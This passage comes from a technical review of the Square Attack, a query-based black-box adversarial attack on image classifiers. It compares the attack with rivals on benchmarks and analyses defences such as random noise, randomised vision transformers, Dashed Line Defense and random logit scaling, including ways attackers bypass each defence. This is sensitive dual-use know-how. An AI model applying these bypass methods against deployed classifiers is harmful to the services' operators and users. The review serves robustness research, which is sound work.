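With $k=50$, or 0.1% of the pixels in a 224×224 image, and up to 10,000 queries, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of 500 ImageNet images after the attack, and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. These figures include images the networks misclassified before the attack. The best white-box attack with the same $k$ reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Croce and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient methods to the discrete choice of which pixels to change. With 150 pixels, their attack fooled VGG-16 on every image it had classified correctly, with a median of 25 queries.

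Both are ordinary convolutional networks, and ResNet-50 is the network on which the Square Attack needed less than a quarter as many queries with squares as with scattered pixels. The best update for the same kind of network therefore depends on the budget. If the attacker can change only 50 pixels, a 7 by 7 square uses 49 of them in one place, where only a few may matter, while scattered pixels can each go where they do the most damage. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every pixel, so the difficulty is finding the right signs quickly, and squares help because they set many signs at once.

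A limit on the number of changed pixels can still allow a perturbation that exceeds the L2 limit of 5 used in the ImageNet tests. If 50 mid-grey pixels each move to a corner of the colour range, all 150 of their values change by 0.5, and the perturbation has an L2 norm of 6.1. Changing every value in the image by 0.05 gives a much larger norm of 19.4.

Random search is much less effective when the attacker may change only one pixel. Roith and colleagues tested several optimisers under this limit with 1,000 ImageNet images. Their consensus-based method succeeded on 7.5% of images for Inception v3 and 11.0% for VGG-16 within 10,000 queries, and on 15.0% for AlexNet, an older network, within 40,000. A (1+1) evolution strategy, which shares the Square Attack's keep-or-discard rule, succeeded on 4.3%, 4.8% and 5.9% respectively, usually within 30 queries when it did succeed. A likely reason for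 the low rates is that a one-pixel attacker must give up the current pixel to try another, so it cannot accumulate helpful changes as the Square Attack does by adding squares.

### Single pixels under an L-infinity budget

An attacker can also change one pixel at a time, even when the budget allows changing them all. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tries all eight combinations of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ in a pixel's three channels, keeps the best if it lowers the loss, and moves on to the next pixel. It orders the pixels using a second network, whose gradients the attacker can compute, so that those likely to matter most come first.

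They argue that attacks on blocks search only some of the perturbations available to an attack on pixels, so they can't guarantee finding the best one. This is correct for the Square Attack on ImageNet. In the untargeted attack, the squares are never narrower than 3 pixels, and the last square it accepts stays whole, so it could never produce a checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, the squares shrink to single pixels, so the attack can produce every pattern of signs.

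But a larger search space is of little use if the attacker can't search it in time. Eight queries per pixel come to 401,408 for one pass over a 224-pixel image. With 20,000 queries, the attack reaches 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 rose with the query limit as follows:

| Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% |
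| 50,000 | 89.2% |
| 100,000 | 98.1% |
| 200,000 | 99.6% |
| 400,000 | 99.9% |

With the same budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 99.7% success rate for the Square Attack on ResNet-50, with successful attacks needing 652 queries on average. The two tests used different samples of images, but that difference could hardly explain such a large gap.

Without the L-infinity limit, however, GreedyPixel fooled the same ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 queries, enough to test about 120 pixels. The network and the pixel-by-pixel search were the same as before, and only how far each pixel could move was different. This result is therefore the most direct evidence that the constraint affects which unit works best.

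Changing single pixels also helps when the attacker wants the change to be invisible. Wang and colleagues report that, in a study with thirty participants, 49 of 50 ImageNet examples made under the 4/255 limit were indistinguishable from the originals. Leaving 95% of the pixels unchanged doesn't help an attacker who cares only about the number of queries.

### Dilated convolutions

If squares work because of how convolutional filters cover the image, changing the filters should change the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three networks with dilated convolutions, in which a filter's weights are spread out with gaps between them. A 3 by 3 filter with one-pixel gaps, for instance, reads nine pixels from a 5 by 5 window. The budget was 0.05, and the attack succeeded on every image:

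| Network | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| DRN-A-50 | 86 | 12 |
| DRN-C-42 | 57 | 7 |
| DRN-D-38 | 48 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, for comparison | 73 | 11 |

This seems hard to reconcile with the count of filter positions in Proposition 3. A solid 6 by 6 square contains only 4 complete positions of the dilated filter just described, while a 6 by 6 grid of 36 pixels with one-pixel gaps contains 16. For such a filter, the sparse grid should therefore work better than the solid square.

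However, these networks use dilation only in their later layers and have an ordinary convolution as their first layer, so the experiment does not test Proposition 3. It shows that the attack still works after a considerable change deeper in the network, but all three networks are convolutional, and the experiment included no other shape of update.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are a more demanding test. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same linear map to each. This step is a convolution whose filters move 16 pixels at a time, so their positions never overlap. Later layers use attention, which combines information from all the patches. A square 50 pixels wide usually contains only four complete patches, and the squares used after query 1,000, which are at most 13 pixels wide, contain none. If the attack worked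 mainly by fitting complete filter positions into squares, transformers should resist it better than they resist other attacks.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) gives some evidence of this for ordinary transformers. Its attack, RIBA, had a far lower median query count than the Square Attack on ViT-B/16. On Inception v3, the Square Attack was faster on most images, although RIBA did better on the hard ones. The paper concludes that the starting stripes suit convolutional networks and work poorly on transformers. This is plausible, since the median depends heavily on the start. But RIBA's whole search method differs from the Square Attack's, so the result doesn't show that the stripes are responsible. A better test would be to run the Square Attack on ViT-B/16 starting from stripes and then from noise.

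ViT-B/16 is also harder to fool with attacks that don't use squares. In the tests by Wang and colleagues at 4/255, GreedyPixel succeeded on 84.7% of images for VGG-19, 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 37.8% for ViT-B/16. Success rates for two attacks guided by another network's gradients followed the same order. GreedyPixel was guided by a convolutional network, which may have made it less effective against the transformer. This effect is probably small, because GreedyPixel still succeeded on 54.9% of images for ResNet-50 when it processed the pixels in random order. A low success rate for the Square Attack on ViT-B/16 would therefore not show that the squares are the cause.

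Adversarially trained networks allow a closer comparison, because some research groups have released convolutional networks and transformers of similar size with similar training. The results for four such networks come from the 19-network test by Oe and colleagues, again after 1,000 queries and in per cent. ConvNeXt is convolutional, and Swin is a transformer that mostly computes attention within small windows. SignHunter divides the image into horizontal bands instead of squares:

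| Trained by | Network | SignHunter | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 28.2 | 29.8 | 31.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 28.6 | 30.1 | 32.4 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B | 28.8 | 30.4 | 32.6 |

The Square Attack did slightly better against the transformer in both pairs. The gaps are well under one point, so small differences in accuracy before the attack could explain them. The Square Attack's lead over SignHunter is about as large on the transformers (1.8 and 1.6 points) as on the convolutional networks (1.5 points on both). If convolution were the main reason for using squares instead of bands, that lead should be smaller on the transformers.

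These pairs still can't rule out a role for the first layer, because the networks in each pair begin in much the same way and differ mainly in their later layers. Both networks from Singh and colleagues start with a few ordinary convolutional layers, and both from Liu and colleagues start by cutting the image into 4-pixel patches.

### Training as an alternative explanation

Differences in training can look like differences between architectures. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Their versions classified 76.9% and 76.8% of ImageNet images correctly. After adversarial training, the transformer kept 35.5% robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, and ResNet-50 kept 26.4%. When they replaced the ReLU units in ResNet-50 with GELU, the smoother unit that DeiT-S uses, the network was still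 convolutional, but its robust accuracy also rose to 35.5%.

AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, but it counts an image as fooled if any of its four attacks succeeds. Since the other three use gradients, the matching scores are weak evidence about the Square Attack alone.

Their experiment with visible patches is closer to the question of squares. The attack placed four textured patches on the image, covering at most 10% of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S still classified 47.7% of images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Differences in training can explain this gap without any particular weakness of convolution to local changes. DeiT-S had trained with strong data augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and ResNet-50 had not. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone raised its score to 49.1%, and adding random image distortions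 raised it to 52.4%, both above DeiT-S.

Networks may therefore be vulnerable to rectangular changes partly because such changes are rare in their training images. The patches in this experiment completely replaced part of the picture, whereas the Square Attack slightly shifts the picture's colours, so the result may not carry over. Even so, a comparison under the Square Attack would have to use networks matched in augmentation as well as size and accuracy.

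None of these experiments isolates convolution as the cause. To test this, one could train a convolutional network and a transformer in the same way, then attack both with squares and with scattered pixels. If convolution is responsible, squares should have a much smaller advantage on the transformer. If the advantage is about the same, the more likely explanation is that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to matter in the same way, whichever kind of network processes them.

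## Comparisons with other attacks

Other attacks differ from the Square Attack in many ways at once, so comparisons can show how well the Square Attack performs, but rarely why. Ranking the attacks is also difficult, because the result depends on how the comparison treats failed attacks and how well the experimenter has set up the other methods.

### The 2020 benchmark

Andriushchenko and colleagues used what was then the standard design. They attacked three normally trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the results for an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The query columns show the average, with the median in brackets, and cover successful attacks only:

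| Attack | Failures, Inception v3 | Failures, ResNet-50 | Failures, VGG-16 | Queries, Inception v3 | Queries, ResNet-50 | Queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 957 (218) | 727 (136) | 394 (36) |
| Fixed grid | 1.5% | – | – | 722 (237) | – | – |
| Evolution strategy, continuous | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 630 (259) | 270 (143) | 219 (107) |
| Evolution strategy, discrete | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 424 (20) | 417 (20) | 211 (2) |
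| SignHunter | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 471 (95) | 129 (39) | 95 (43) |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 (24) | 73 (11) | 31 (1) |

Bandits, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, estimates gradients. The fixed grid is the attack by Moon and colleagues, and the evolution strategies are those of Meunier and colleagues. SignHunter came closest overall but needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average as the Square Attack. The Square Attack trails in only one entry, the median on Inception v3, where it needed 24 queries and the discrete evolution strategy needed 20.

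The median query counts mostly reflect how the attacks begin, because at least half of the Square Attack's successes on VGG-16 came from the stripes alone, and at least half of those on ResNet-50 came within the first ten squares.

On ResNet-50, the faster half of the Square Attack's successes took between 1 and 11 queries each. Since the overall average was 73, the slower half must have averaged between 135 and 145. The same calculation gives 219 to 257 for SignHunter. On the other two networks, SignHunter's slower half needed more than twice as many queries on average as the Square Attack's. The Square Attack's lead therefore extends well beyond the images that its initial stripes fool immediately.

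The figures for the fixed grid and the evolution strategies come from their own papers, which used different samples of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits and SignHunter themselves. They also fixed a bug in the Bandits code, which chose its test images without rescaling the pixel values as the networks expect. On VGG-16, they measured a failure rate of 2.0% for Bandits, compared with 8.4% in the Bandits paper.

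When Wang repeated the test in 2022, the Square Attack's averages were close to the originals, but Bandits failed on 8.4%, 3.4% and 4.6% of images, more than twice the rates in the 2020 benchmark. Wang may have used the uncorrected code. The Square Attack's lead over a rival can vary a lot with the rival's implementation.

### Averages that leave out failures

In the L2 tests, with a budget of 5, the rivals were Bandits and SimBA, an attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2019. SimBA adds or subtracts one pattern at a time, here a cosine wave, and keeps it if the true class's probability falls. It appears to be faster than the Square Attack on two of the three networks, but only if one ignores its failures:

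| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average, own successes | Average, images all three attacks solved | Average, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 3,970 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 1,732 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA | 12.7% | 582 | 563 | 1,778 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 | 682 |
| VGG-16 | SimBA | 7.9% | 452 | 421 | 1,206 |
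| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 217 | 454 |

As in the L2 ablation, leaving failures out of the average query count favours an attack that fails on hard images. On ResNet-50, the Square Attack needed an average of 2,000 to 3,000 queries on images that at least one rival failed on. Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing the averages on the images on which all three attacks succeeded. The Square Attack's average fell by more than half, while SimBA's barely changed because nearly all its successes were among those images.

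That correction is also flawed, because it discards the hard images, on which the attacks differ most. The last column keeps every image. The Square Attack leads on all three networks by both measures. It also leads Bandits, which failed on 7% to 10% of the images and needed at least 1.5 times as many queries as the Square Attack on the images solved in common.

### SimBA's plateau

SimBA's success rate rises for a while and then stops rising, however many queries remain. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this to the fact that its steps are orthogonal to one another. If every accepted step has length $s$, the squared lengths add up, so after $k$ accepted steps the perturbation has norm

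$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2=s\sqrt{k}.$$

SimBA takes steps of length $s$ in orthogonal directions, so it reaches an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ after $(\epsilon/s)^2$ steps. With steps of length 0.2 and a budget of 5, that is 625 steps. By then, some of the early steps may no longer be useful, but later steps cannot cancel them because all the directions are orthogonal. The L2 Square Attack avoids this problem by removing the perturbation from one window whenever it adds to another.

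Shorter steps would postpone the plateau, but each would achieve less. The comparison is also slightly unfair to SimBA, which is designed to keep the perturbation small and has no fixed budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore counted it as failing whenever the perturbation's norm exceeded 5.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks on Inception v3 gave a mixed result. Under the L-infinity budget, with up to 100,000 queries, the Square Attack never failed and averaged 4,584 queries, against 6,662 for the best rival, the continuous evolution strategy. Under the L2 budget, with up to 60,000 queries, it failed more often than both rivals:

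| Attack | Failure rate | Average, own successes | Average, failures counted as 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 30,200 |
| SimBA | 25.5% | 30,576 | 38,100 |
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 33,300 |

Bandits needs about 9% fewer queries than the Square Attack when failures are counted. The Square Attack has the lowest average over its own successes, but that average favours it here because it leaves out failures. The test used only 200 images, so the gap of nine percentage points in the failure rate could be partly chance. Even so, this is the clearest case in the original paper of another attack doing better than the Square Attack.

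### Comparisons with gradient-based attacks

A score-based attack should normally do worse than a white-box attack, which has far more information. Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for cases where it does better. They started with two adversarially trained MNIST networks that many research groups had already attacked, mostly using gradients and with no limit on computing time. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the best earlier attack had reduced the robust accuracy of the first network, by Madry and colleagues, to 88.13%. The Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%, a difference of 12 images on a test set of 10,000. On the second network, which was trained with a method called TRADES, it lowered the record from 93.33% to 92.58%, a difference of 75 images.

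These results took 50 runs per image with up to 20,000 queries each, so every image that survived took a million queries. For the first network, that is about 8.8 billion queries. This is practical for someone testing their own small network, but not for an attacker who has to query someone else's service.

The attack needed much less effort when the gradients were misleading. The network by Madry and colleagues was trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, and its gradients are a poor guide for L2 attacks. The table shows its robust accuracy under L2 budgets. PGD is projected gradient descent, with 1 or 100 random starting points. The score-based attacks had 10,000 queries, and the Square Attack ran only once:

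| L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 starts fails on more than a third of the images, even though at most 2.4% are safe. PGD improves steadily with extra starts, which suggests that single runs often get stuck.

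Attacks that don't use gradients can also have this problem. SignHunter has little effect on the network because its L2 version changes every pixel by the same magnitude. SimBA changed one pixel at a time by 0.5, so by the formula above it used up a budget of 2.5 after about 25 accepted steps.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested two defences that penalise the model's scores during training. Clean Logit Pairing penalises differences between the scores of different images, and Logit Squeezing penalises large scores. On MNIST, PGD with one start left robust accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6% respectively. Previous work had needed up to 10,000 starts to bring these down to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of the Square Attack with 20,000 queries reached 6.1% and 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 starts beat the Square Attack on both defences. The gap was larger on Logit Squeezing, where PGD left 1.7% and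 the Square Attack 7.2%.

The gap between PGD and the Square Attack was largest on post-averaging, a defence that averages the network's outputs over random points around the image. The defence clearly masks gradients. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, PGD lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 77.3% to 76.1%, but the Square Attack lowered it to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under the Square Attack.

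Results like these explain why the Square Attack is part of AutoAttack. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it did better than AutoAttack's white-box attacks on all nine MNIST networks tested.

### Later benchmarks

The 2020 benchmark compared the attack with rivals that are now at least six years old. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, putting 29 query-based attacks, 16 of which use scores, into one codebase. Each untargeted attack was allowed 10,000 queries, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 or an L2 budget of 3. In the 2025 version of the results, the Square Attack is the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter is the best of those that estimate gradients from queries alone.

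Four other attacks, MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack, did better than both. All four use surrogate models, which are other networks for the same task whose gradients the attacker can compute. An adversarial example for one network often works on another, so the attacker can use a surrogate to find promising perturbations before querying the target.

This helps an attacker who has a suitable surrogate, but it doesn't show that the search method is better. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks in *SoK* and found that claimed improvements often disappear when the older attack gets the same knowledge as the new one. In one case, giving surrogates to a baseline that had lost overturned the published ranking. The same could be tried with the Square Attack by starting it from a surrogate's perturbation instead of stripes. Among attacks that see all the scores, Suya and colleagues regard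 efficient random search as the state of the art for perturbations within a fixed budget.

Surrogates also have to resemble the target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks, including the Square Attack, on ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255, and found that even simple adversarial training stopped most of them. Against the most robust networks, BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones.

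### New attacks under equal query limits

Some newer attacks beat the published Square Attack without using a surrogate model of the target. *Superpixel Attack* does so mainly on adversarially trained networks, and the learned version by Yatsura and colleagues does so mainly in short runs. The consensus-based variant by Roith and colleagues comes close but does not beat it. All three build on the idea of changing compact regions.

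*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* introduced a more independent attack, RIBA, in September 2026. RIBA stores every perturbation it tries and the resulting loss, and uses these records to train a very small network, the critic, to predict the loss of untried perturbations. It then uses the critic to adjust the distribution from which it draws the next perturbation, making 120 adjustments per query. RIBA thus uses the size of each change in loss and the results of failed attempts, both of which the Square Attack discards. The two attacks have the same objective, because the difference between the logarithms of two class probabilities equals the difference between the classes' scores.

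Both attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet:

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
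| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA clearly outperforms the Square Attack only on CIFAR-10, where RIBA's settings were tuned on the same ResNet-18 used in the comparison. The Square Attack ran with its suggested settings, so this comparison somewhat favors RIBA. On the transformer, RIBA has a lower median query count but needs about 50% more queries on average.

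RIBA also looks better on hard images. For the hardest 5% on Inception v3, it averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for the Square Attack. These averages seem to exclude failures, and RIBA failed on eight images while the Square Attack failed on four. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would narrow the gap, raising the averages to about 3,160 for RIBA and 3,310 for the Square Attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RIBA matched PGD's success rate of 18% on 100 images, but that test didn't include the Square Attack.

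*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that the Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the paper's own method made smaller perturbations but succeeded less often on ImageNet. The Square Attack is designed to use nearly its whole perturbation budget and stop at its first success, so it does not minimize the perturbation. A fairer test would lower that budget until the attack began to fail.

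The choice of loss can also make the Square Attack a weak baseline. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran it on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries. It succeeded on 98.7% of images with the usual margin loss but on 85.0% with cross-entropy, which in an untargeted attack only lowers the true class's probability. They argue that with cross-entropy the attack drifts, raising one wrong class for a while and then another. When they made it commit early to whichever wrong class was leading, its success rate rose to 98.0%. A new attack could therefore seem to beat the Square Attack by 13 points just because the Square Attack was run with the wrong loss.

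Even their margin-loss run looks weak next to the original results. It needed a median of 366 queries, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 213 on ResNet-50 with half the budget. Different network weights or a different starting size for the squares could explain this. Bandits succeeded on only 25% of ResNet-50 images, compared with 98.6% in the 2020 benchmark. It had a smaller budget than in 2020 and only 5,000 iterations, but the drop is so large that Bandits is a doubtful baseline too.

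On adversarially trained networks, the number of images an attack fools may be a better measure than its average number of queries. When Tariolle and Yger attacked a robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 queries or never succeeded on most of the 50 images, and only nine or ten fell in between. It failed on almost the same images whether it was untargeted, settled on a target class early, or was given a good one from the start. An attack that only speeds up the search therefore has little to gain on such a network.

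## Defences that disturb the scores

Post-averaging masks a network's gradients but seems to leave its scores comparable from one query to the next, and the Square Attack broke it almost completely. Other defences interfere with the comparison of scores. The attack uses that comparison to check whether the loss fell, and it can't make progress if the result is often wrong.

### How noise misleads the search

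Suppose a square lowers the true margin loss by 0.02, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every loss the attacker measures. If the attacker measures both images afresh, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt2$, or 0.071. The chance of rejecting this good square is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.071}\right)\approx0.39,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A square that raises the loss by 0.02 has the same 39% chance of being accepted. The descent inequality in the convergence proof fails at this point, because it relies on the search never moving to a worse image.

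The actual attack does worse than this, because it never measures the current image again. It keeps the loss it recorded when it accepted that image, and it tends to accept images whose readings were too low, so one such reading can block many later improvements. If the current image has a true loss of 0.60 but a recorded loss of 0.50, a new image with a true loss of 0.58 beats the record only 5.5% of the time. After 1,000 queries with no real change in the loss, the lowest reading would be about 0.16 below the true loss, and a real improvement of 0.02 would then be accepted about once in 440 tries.

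An attacker who knows about the noise can measure the current image again at each step, which doubles the number of queries, or average several readings of each image. Averaging ten readings of each image lowers the chance of rejecting the good square from 39% to 19%, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.2%. Researchers call this method "expectation over transformation". It reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

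Noise can also help the attacker. If the true margin is 0.10, about one query in 44 returns a negative margin. The attack then stops and records a success, even though the classifier still labels that image correctly nearly every time. Success rates against defences that can change the predicted class may therefore be too high unless the researchers query the final image again.

### Noise on the image

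The simplest of these defences adds Gaussian noise to every image before the network classifies it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested it with attacks they had tuned against it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 73.0% and raised the Square Attack's failure rate from 0% to 10.1%. On a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% and the failure rate rose from 2% to 11.6%.

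Training the network further on noisy images let it tolerate more noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the attack's failure rate reached 37.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.6% on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 71.2%. The noise helped more on a ResNet-50 that was already adversarially trained, where it raised the failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Averaging offset much of the noise's effect. In a separate ImageNet test with 10,000 queries in total, the Square Attack failed on 35.3% of images with one reading per image, 20.0% with five and 17.1% with ten. For NES, the gradient estimator, averaging slightly raised the failure rate, from 76.2% to 78.1%. The Square Attack usually needs few steps, so it can use several queries on each without running out.

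The attacker can also take larger steps, so that the real change in the loss stands out from the noise. Gradient estimators can't enlarge their steps much, because a long step no longer measures the local slope. When Qin and colleagues raised NES's probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, its failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. They found that the Square Attack tolerated steps of up to 0.3, and that raising the step from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled its average number of queries. The two methods' step sizes aren't directly comparable, because NES's is a change in pixel values and the Square Attack's is the size of the square.

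It is fairer to compare the changes by their L2 norms. On a 224-pixel colour image, noise of 0.02 has a norm of about 7.8 and a probe of 0.01 has a norm of about 3.9. A square changes the image by up to 8.7 when it is 50 pixels wide, but by only 0.5 when it is 3 pixels wide. The noise should therefore disrupt the attack most in its late stages, when the squares are small.

Qin and colleagues also prove a limit on how often noise can reverse the comparison:

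$$P(\text{wrong sign})\le\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $h$ is the true change in the loss, and $L_0$ is the steepest slope of the loss. *Dashed Line Defense* objects that this is an upper bound, while a defender needs a lower one. The bound is also too loose to be useful here. A square of side 50 can't change the loss by more than $8.7L_0$, so with $\nu = 0.02$ the bound is at least 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

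### Randomness inside vision transformers

A defender can also randomise the network instead of the image. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried three ways of doing this in vision transformers. One shuffles the position labels of a few image patches, another drops a few patches, and the third ignores randomly chosen dimensions when the network computes attention. These are the results for ViT-small, a small transformer, with the Square Attack:

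| Defence | Accuracy | Attack failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 1.2% |
| Gaussian noise on the image | 81.4% | 72.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Dropped patches | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| Shuffled positions | 81.4% | 92.6% |
| Reduced attention | 81.0% | 95.4% |

The new methods seem to have almost no drawbacks, but the test was weak. The attack had only 100 iterations and started with $p=0.8$, so a defence that delayed it past the hundredth step would count as having stopped it. The new methods also lost their advantage over older ones on a smaller transformer, ViT-tiny. Adding noise inside every layer, an older method, made the attack fail on 72.2% of images. The best of the three new methods made it fail on 72.1% and had slightly lower accuracy.

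Gu and colleagues did not test averaging. They argue that it would fail because networks are highly non-linear and because it requires too many queries. The second reason is doubtful for the Square Attack, because averaging helped it in the 2021 tests without extra queries.

### Traps in the loss

Random defences can change the predicted class, and averaging weakens them. A deterministic defence can avoid both problems by keeping the predicted class and changing the scores by a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, does this in two versions. The linear version makes the visible loss rise while the true loss falls, except for occasional jumps. The sine version makes the visible loss alternately rise and fall.

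Both are weak against an attacker who accepts squares that raise the visible loss. *Dashed Line Defense* tested a Square Attack that reverses direction after 23 steps without progress. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly, with 2,500 queries each. Reversing cut the share of images still classified correctly from 73.4% to 22.2% against the linear version and from 52.4% to 36.8% against the sine version.

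The defence proposed in that paper, DLD, tries to mislead both directions at once. With the settings in the tests, it divides true margins into intervals 6 units long and each interval into strips 0.12 units wide. For a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6, it returns

$$1.8+0.7L\quad\text{or}\quad1.8-0.3L,$$

switching between the two rules from one strip to the next. Suppose the attacker's current image has a true margin of 4.90 and then tries four better ones:

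| True margin | Returned margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4.90 | 5.23 | Current image |
| 4.75 | 0.375 | Accept |
| 4.60 | 5.02 | Reject |
| 4.00 | 0.60 | Reject |
| 1.00 | 2.50 | Reject |

After accepting the second image, the attack can't accept any better one in the same interval. It can succeed only if a single square takes the true margin from 4.75 to below zero.

*Dashed Line Defense* proves that the trap is very hard to escape if each step changes the loss only slightly. A version of the attack that chooses between the two rules at random, with steps that change the margin by less than 0.5, succeeds with probability at most one in 2,048. But in the experiments, the ordinary Square Attack still fooled the WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of images. Its stripes and first large squares can change the margin by much more than 0.5, and some images start with a margin below 6, so the theorem does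 not always apply.

DLD's lowest result on this network, 60.9% of images surviving, came from the attack that uses simulated annealing. But 58.1% of images survived that attack on the same network with no defence, while only 1.6% survived the ordinary attack. The 60.9% is therefore due more to the weakness of the attack than to DLD.

An attacker who knows the settings can do better by inverting the formula. The first rule always returns more than 1.8 and the second always less, so the returned margin shows which rule applied. For example, a returned margin of 0.375 must come from the second rule, so the true margin is $(1.8-0.375)/0.3 = 4.75$. The same method works in every other interval, so one query is enough to undo the defence. Keeping the settings secret would help, although an attacker could probably estimate them from a series of gradually changing images.

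The paper considers an attacker who repeats a query to the random version until the same image has returned two different losses, then uses the higher one. It estimates that this takes five queries on average when both rules are equally likely. The correct average is three, so the random version is even easier to bypass than the paper estimates.

DLD does not reduce accuracy, but it distorts confidence. If the scores are logits, the raw values that a network converts into probabilities, a margin of 4.75 means that the top class is about 115 times as likely as the runner-up. The returned margin of 0.375 would make it only 1.5 times as likely.

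### Random scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query. The factor is positive, so the order of the classes and the accuracy stay the same. If the true margin is 0.7 and the factor is 0.6, the attacker records 0.42. When a later square lowers the true margin to 0.5, the attack accepts it only if the new factor is below 0.84. With factors between 0.5 and 10, this happens 3.6% of the time, and with factors up to 1,000 it almost never does.

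On ResNet-50, the scaling lowered the Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6% with the narrow range and 48.5% with the wide one. With the wide range, successful attacks took 14 queries on average. In the 2020 ablation, the attack succeeded on about half the images within 11 queries against an undefended ResNet-50. The defence therefore seems to allow attacks that succeed with the stripes or the first few squares, and to stop the search soon afterwards.

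Averaging takes many readings here because the factors vary so much. With the narrow range on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 40.5% of images with one reading each and 55.5% with ten. With a hundred readings, it succeeded on 72% to 74% for every range tested.

Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits. In that case averaging is unnecessary, because the attacker can minimise

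$$\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{\operatorname{sd}(z_1,\dots,z_K)},$$

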